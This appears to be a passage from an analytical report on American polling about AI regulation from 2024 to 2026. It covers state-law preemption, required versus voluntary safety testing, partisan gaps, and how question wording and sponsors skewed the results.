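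The parties were within 5 points of each other on every proposal, and Republicans were at least as supportive as Democrats of government tests and audits. Overall support changed little from Biden's presidency to Trump's, except that support for the weapons treaty fell 7 points. The first survey covered only registered voters and the second covered all adults, so changes of two or three points are weak evidence that opinion shifted.

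Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making programs convincing. More respondents, between 77% and 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing.

This method largely answers the objection that respondents invent opinions on the spot, because it gives them information to base their opinions on. However, the results describe what people think after a briefing, which most voters never get. The comparisons used in a briefing can also affect the answers. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, respondents read that the preventive approach was "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Most people accept drug testing, so the comparison probably increased support for the proposals. A comparison with licences for small businesses might have reduced it.

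Only 7.9% of the people invited from the opt-in panels took part. Those willing to read briefings on AI policy may be unusually open to government action, although weighting by party should prevent an obvious partisan skew. The first three proposals concern programs that make decisions about areas like healthcare, banking and jobs, so they are closer to the order's guidance on discrimination than to its reporting rule for the most powerful models.

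### Where did the parties stand in late 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, Republicans and Democrats were further apart on the speed of AI development than on whether to control it. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the US, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

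This 22-point gap is much larger than the 5-point gap YouGov (2026) found for The Economist around the end of May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Republican opinion may have changed over the summer. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump resisted calls for a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the two pollsters used different panels and wording, so confirming a change would require asking the same question again.

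Democrats and Republicans agreed on some of the most popular goals for government. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The parties also gave similar answers on promoting innovation, which about half of adults rated as highly. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm, and Republicans put more on economic growth and competition with countries such as China. But people can rate several goals as important without choosing between them, and a Republican who wants both human control and a lead over China might accept weaker rules if the two conflicted.

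Neither party was widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling the issue and 67% disapproved. But only 23% trusted the Democratic Party to handle it better, while 21% trusted the Republican Party and 39% trusted neither. Voters had been almost as evenly split between Biden and Trump on the issue in January 2024, so the Democrats had gained little from Trump's poor ratings.

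## Did the administration's deregulation match what voters wanted?

The administration's deregulation mostly did not match what voters wanted on the two issues that pollsters covered best. Voters opposed blocking state AI laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them, and they preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones. The administration was closer to public opinion in wanting a single national standard and an American lead over China.

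### State laws and the Action Plan

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This was a form of preemption, in which federal action stops states from making or enforcing their own laws. On 18 June, YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 about the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 18% supported it, 55% opposed it and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

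The question was short and contained no arguments, but it was slightly out of date because it was about blocking state regulation outright, as the House bill did. By then, the Senate version let states regulate AI if they gave up some federal money for broadband and AI projects, and a few opponents of the House version might have accepted that. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

Trump presented his AI Action Plan and signed related orders at a Washington summit on 23 July (Fortune, 2025). The plan focused on deregulation and building infrastructure. No pollster appears to have asked about the plan itself. The University of Maryland survey was under way that month, and 84% of its Republican respondents wanted the government to test decision-making programs before they are used. That result is hard to reconcile with deregulation, but it doesn't address the plan's infrastructure goals.

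In November, Republican leaders in Congress again considered preempting state AI laws, this time as part of a military spending bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found 19% in support and 57% opposed, almost the same as in June. Trump voters opposed it 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A draft leaked the month before would have directed the Justice Department and other agencies to challenge those laws.

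### How wording changed the answers on preemption

Two Morning Consult polls gave conflicting impressions of whether voters agreed with Trump. In late November 2025, the firm surveyed 1,978 registered voters for TechNet, a technology trade group, and 75% wanted a single national AI policy, which seemed to match Trump's position. Less than a month later, just after Trump signed his order, it surveyed 1,800 registered voters for Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and 57% wanted states to be able to pass AI laws. Because the same firm ran both surveys, the conflict is much more likely to come from the answer choices offered than from a difference in panels.

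| Sponsor and date | Key words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% not sure |
| TechNet, November 2025 | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states; later 75% and 25% |
| Tech Oversight, December 2025 | States "should have the ability to pass laws" or "should be prohibited from passing laws" | 57% ability, 24% prohibited, 18% not sure |
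| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States "should not be allowed to regulate AI", may regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", or may "set their own AI regulations" | 16% not allowed, 50% until Congress acts, 20% set their own, 14% not sure |

TechNet asked respondents to choose between one national policy and 50 state ones, but didn't ask what should happen until there was a national policy. Tech Oversight asked whether to prohibit state laws, but didn't offer a federal law in their place. Someone who wants Congress to write one set of rules, and wants states to act until it does, would choose the national policy in TechNet's survey and oppose the prohibition in Tech Oversight's.

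The AI Policy Institute was the only one of these sponsors to offer the option of letting states regulate only until Congress acts, and half of its respondents chose it. Those respondents count toward both the 70% who would let states regulate for now and the 66% who would either bar state regulation or allow it only until Congress acts. The second figure is close to TechNet's, so both headlines can be true of the same voters.

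Opinion was less lopsided when a question offered neither a patchwork nor a ban. In February 2025, the Cicero Institute asked who was better suited to develop AI regulations, and 36% chose the federal government, 32% chose the states and 32% were unsure or had no opinion. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found a clearer preference for the federal government, by 59% to 24% among Trump voters and 51% to 27% among Kamala Harris voters.

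The December order roughly matched what voters wanted in its goal but not in its timing. Most voters would accept federal rules in place of state ones, but Congress had passed no general AI law when Trump moved against the states, and it still hadn't by October 2026. The White House also pressed Congress for a federal framework. In TechNet's own poll, 49% wanted Congress to decide on AI laws and 17% wanted the president to, which suggests that voters would have preferred to wait for that framework.

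### What the sponsors added

Question order helped TechNet a little. Before first choosing between the policies, respondents had answered questions about China winning the AI race and had read that a national standard would "keep the U.S. globally competitive". The national policy got 71% in that first vote. Respondents then read many statements, nearly all in favour of national rules, and 75% chose the national policy when asked again. TechNet's list of key findings gives only the second figure. The statements added only 4 points, so the pairing of options probably mattered more. Respondents could not choose "not sure" either time, although between 14% and 22% of them answered "don't know" to the questions in between.

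Tech Oversight's preemption question mentioned Trump's order and came just after questions about Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and a White House dinner for technology executives, which might have led some respondents to side with the states. But the Institute for Family Studies had found the same 57% against preemption a month earlier, without mentioning Trump.

The sponsors' summaries are less reliable than their data. TechNet reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set AI "security standards", but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local authorities to set. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption in November, but only 43% of Trump voters did. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls party differences "negligible" and puts the widest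 at 11 points. In its crosstabs, however, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. All three mistakes favour the sponsor's argument and are easy to catch because the sponsors published the underlying figures.

### Testing before release

In the spring of 2026 the administration moved towards regulation. It had opposed government testing of advanced models before release, but news broke in April that it was considering a formal review process. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the approval of new drugs. In mid-May, Mitchell's sources expected Trump to sign an order when he returned from Beijing.

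The plan was popular. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports a YouGov survey from 7 May in which 82% supported White House vetting of AI systems and 4% opposed it. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters. When YouGov asked about safety evaluations without presenting them as a White House policy, Trump and Harris voters gave about the same answers as each other. Trump's connection with the plan probably put off some Harris voters, much as Biden's name may have put off Republicans in 2024.

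People can support vetting without wanting it to be compulsory. ARI asked 750 Republican voters about this between 8 and 10 May, and 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily and 12% wanted no testing standards. The respondents had already read that Trump was considering government tests and had said on Fox News that there should be safeguards, and they could not answer "not sure". ARI also had a stake in the result because it had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing, according to Rocco in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

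Trump shelved the draft later in May, and on 2 June he signed an order that made review voluntary. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a plain description of each approach, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Majorities of both Democrats (70%) and Republicans (62%) preferred required review, and Trump voters chose it by 59% to 26%. Like ARI, AIPI favours regulation, but its question contained no arguments and had a "not sure" option, so it is a better guide than ARI's to what Republicans thought of compulsory testing. It is also the closest thing to a poll on the June order, which the questionnaire didn't mention.

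AIPI's most striking result deserves more caution because the question was one-sided. When asked to choose between "regulatory guardrails" and "no regulation", 78% of respondents chose guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. AIPI says in its report that its central questions came "with the counterargument attached", but this one did not. AIPI mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control when describing guardrails, but gave no benefits of having no regulation. When AIPI did state the case for helping American companies move quickly, 69% still preferred safety review and 19% preferred a focus on opportunity.

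The 78% support for guardrails in 2026 does not show that support has grown since January 2025, when 73% chose "safety mandates" over no regulation. The 2026 guardrails were easier to accept because, unlike the earlier mandates, they did not come with a certification board.

Politico's poll had the most ambiguous result. Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Politico did not separate those two answers. People who chose broad principles could have been satisfied with the June order, so the poll shows little support among Trump voters for having no policy, but not whether they wanted testing to be compulsory. Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's lead author, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal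 outcome".

One survey from this period had no advocacy group behind it. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from a national voter file in mid-May, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Voters thought rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, with 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats in favor. The choice is abstract, but the result makes it hard to attribute the pattern in the other polls to their sponsors.

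### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and several leading AI companies signed an accord on safety principles, including independent audits. It was voluntary and specified no consequences for companies that broke it. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

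Outside audits were popular. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, and 85% of Republicans in ARI's May survey supported outside audits. But ARI asked about "requiring" audits. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), published two days after the signing, also describes a large majority in favor of requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks.

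The accord did not convince most voters that the government was managing AI's risks. Ipsos began a six-day poll for Reuters the day after the signing. According to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the administration was not taking those risks seriously enough. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter government regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. Many respondents may not have heard of the accord by then. The public had more time to learn about it before the November poll described in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 26% approved of Trump's record on AI. No poll on the December deadlines has appeared yet.

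### The administration's case

Trump's replacement for Biden's order made American dominance in AI the goal, and most voters shared it. In the Cicero Institute's poll, taken within three weeks of the revocation, 73% said it was important for the United States to lead the world in AI. More respondents also wanted to make it easier for companies to develop AI than wanted to make it more difficult, by 50% to 10% for finding cures for rare diseases and by 34% to 17% for national security. These questions mention a benefit but no drawback, a flaw that also inflates support in many questions about safety rules. Even so, they are real evidence of support for removing barriers.

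However, 57% of the same respondents wanted more regulation, so at least 30% wanted both American leadership and more rules. Polls that make people choose between the two are more useful for judging whether voters wanted deregulation, but their results are mixed.

In July 2024, Robertson reported, 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters put protecting Americans from AI harms ahead of beating China. By 2026, Trump's voters were divided. In a Politico poll, 54% of those who did not identify with the MAGA movement said they would put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a later Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the public was split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

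These results give the White House a reasonable case against a slowdown but less of one against testing, because few voters seem to have thought safety reviews would let China take the lead. In AIPI's June survey, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its advantage first, while 17% put developers' freedom to innovate first. Voters could want to beat China and still want the government to check the models. Competition with China also ranked lower than some other concerns. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that slightly under half of adults rated it as highly important for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

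### Why majority opinion did not prevent the repeal

Trump could revoke Biden's order with only a signature. The order consisted mainly of instructions to federal agencies, which now reported to Trump, and the next national election was almost two years away. The moratorium on state AI laws, however, had to pass the Senate, where Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fought it because it would have overridden her state's laws. Governors and state legislators also had their own laws to defend.

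The decision was even safer because AI mattered little to people when they decided how to vote, whatever they thought about it. No pollster appears to have published a figure for how many people based their 2024 vote on AI, but the number was probably tiny. In January 2024, more than a third of voters could not say whether they trusted Biden or Trump more on AI.

AI probably mattered no more to voters in 2024 than in the 2026 midterms, when it was much more prominent but still ranked behind other issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. Navigator Research found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI than before, but that it remained secondary to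 inflation and the economy.

Some polls suggest that Republicans could lose votes over deregulation. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, Trump voters in Republican states said they would oppose Republican candidates who pushed for it. But they were answering questions about AI, and in a real election voters also consider prices, immigration and party loyalty. It is also unclear whether Democrats would benefit. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage on AI in September 2026, while AP-NORC found the parties almost level that month.

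Where AI did become an election issue, the issue was often data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their community. AI rules may affect that opposition. In AIPI's June survey, 57% preferred a local ban when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers. Biden's order, with its reports on safety tests, had not given voters anything to defend that affected them as directly.
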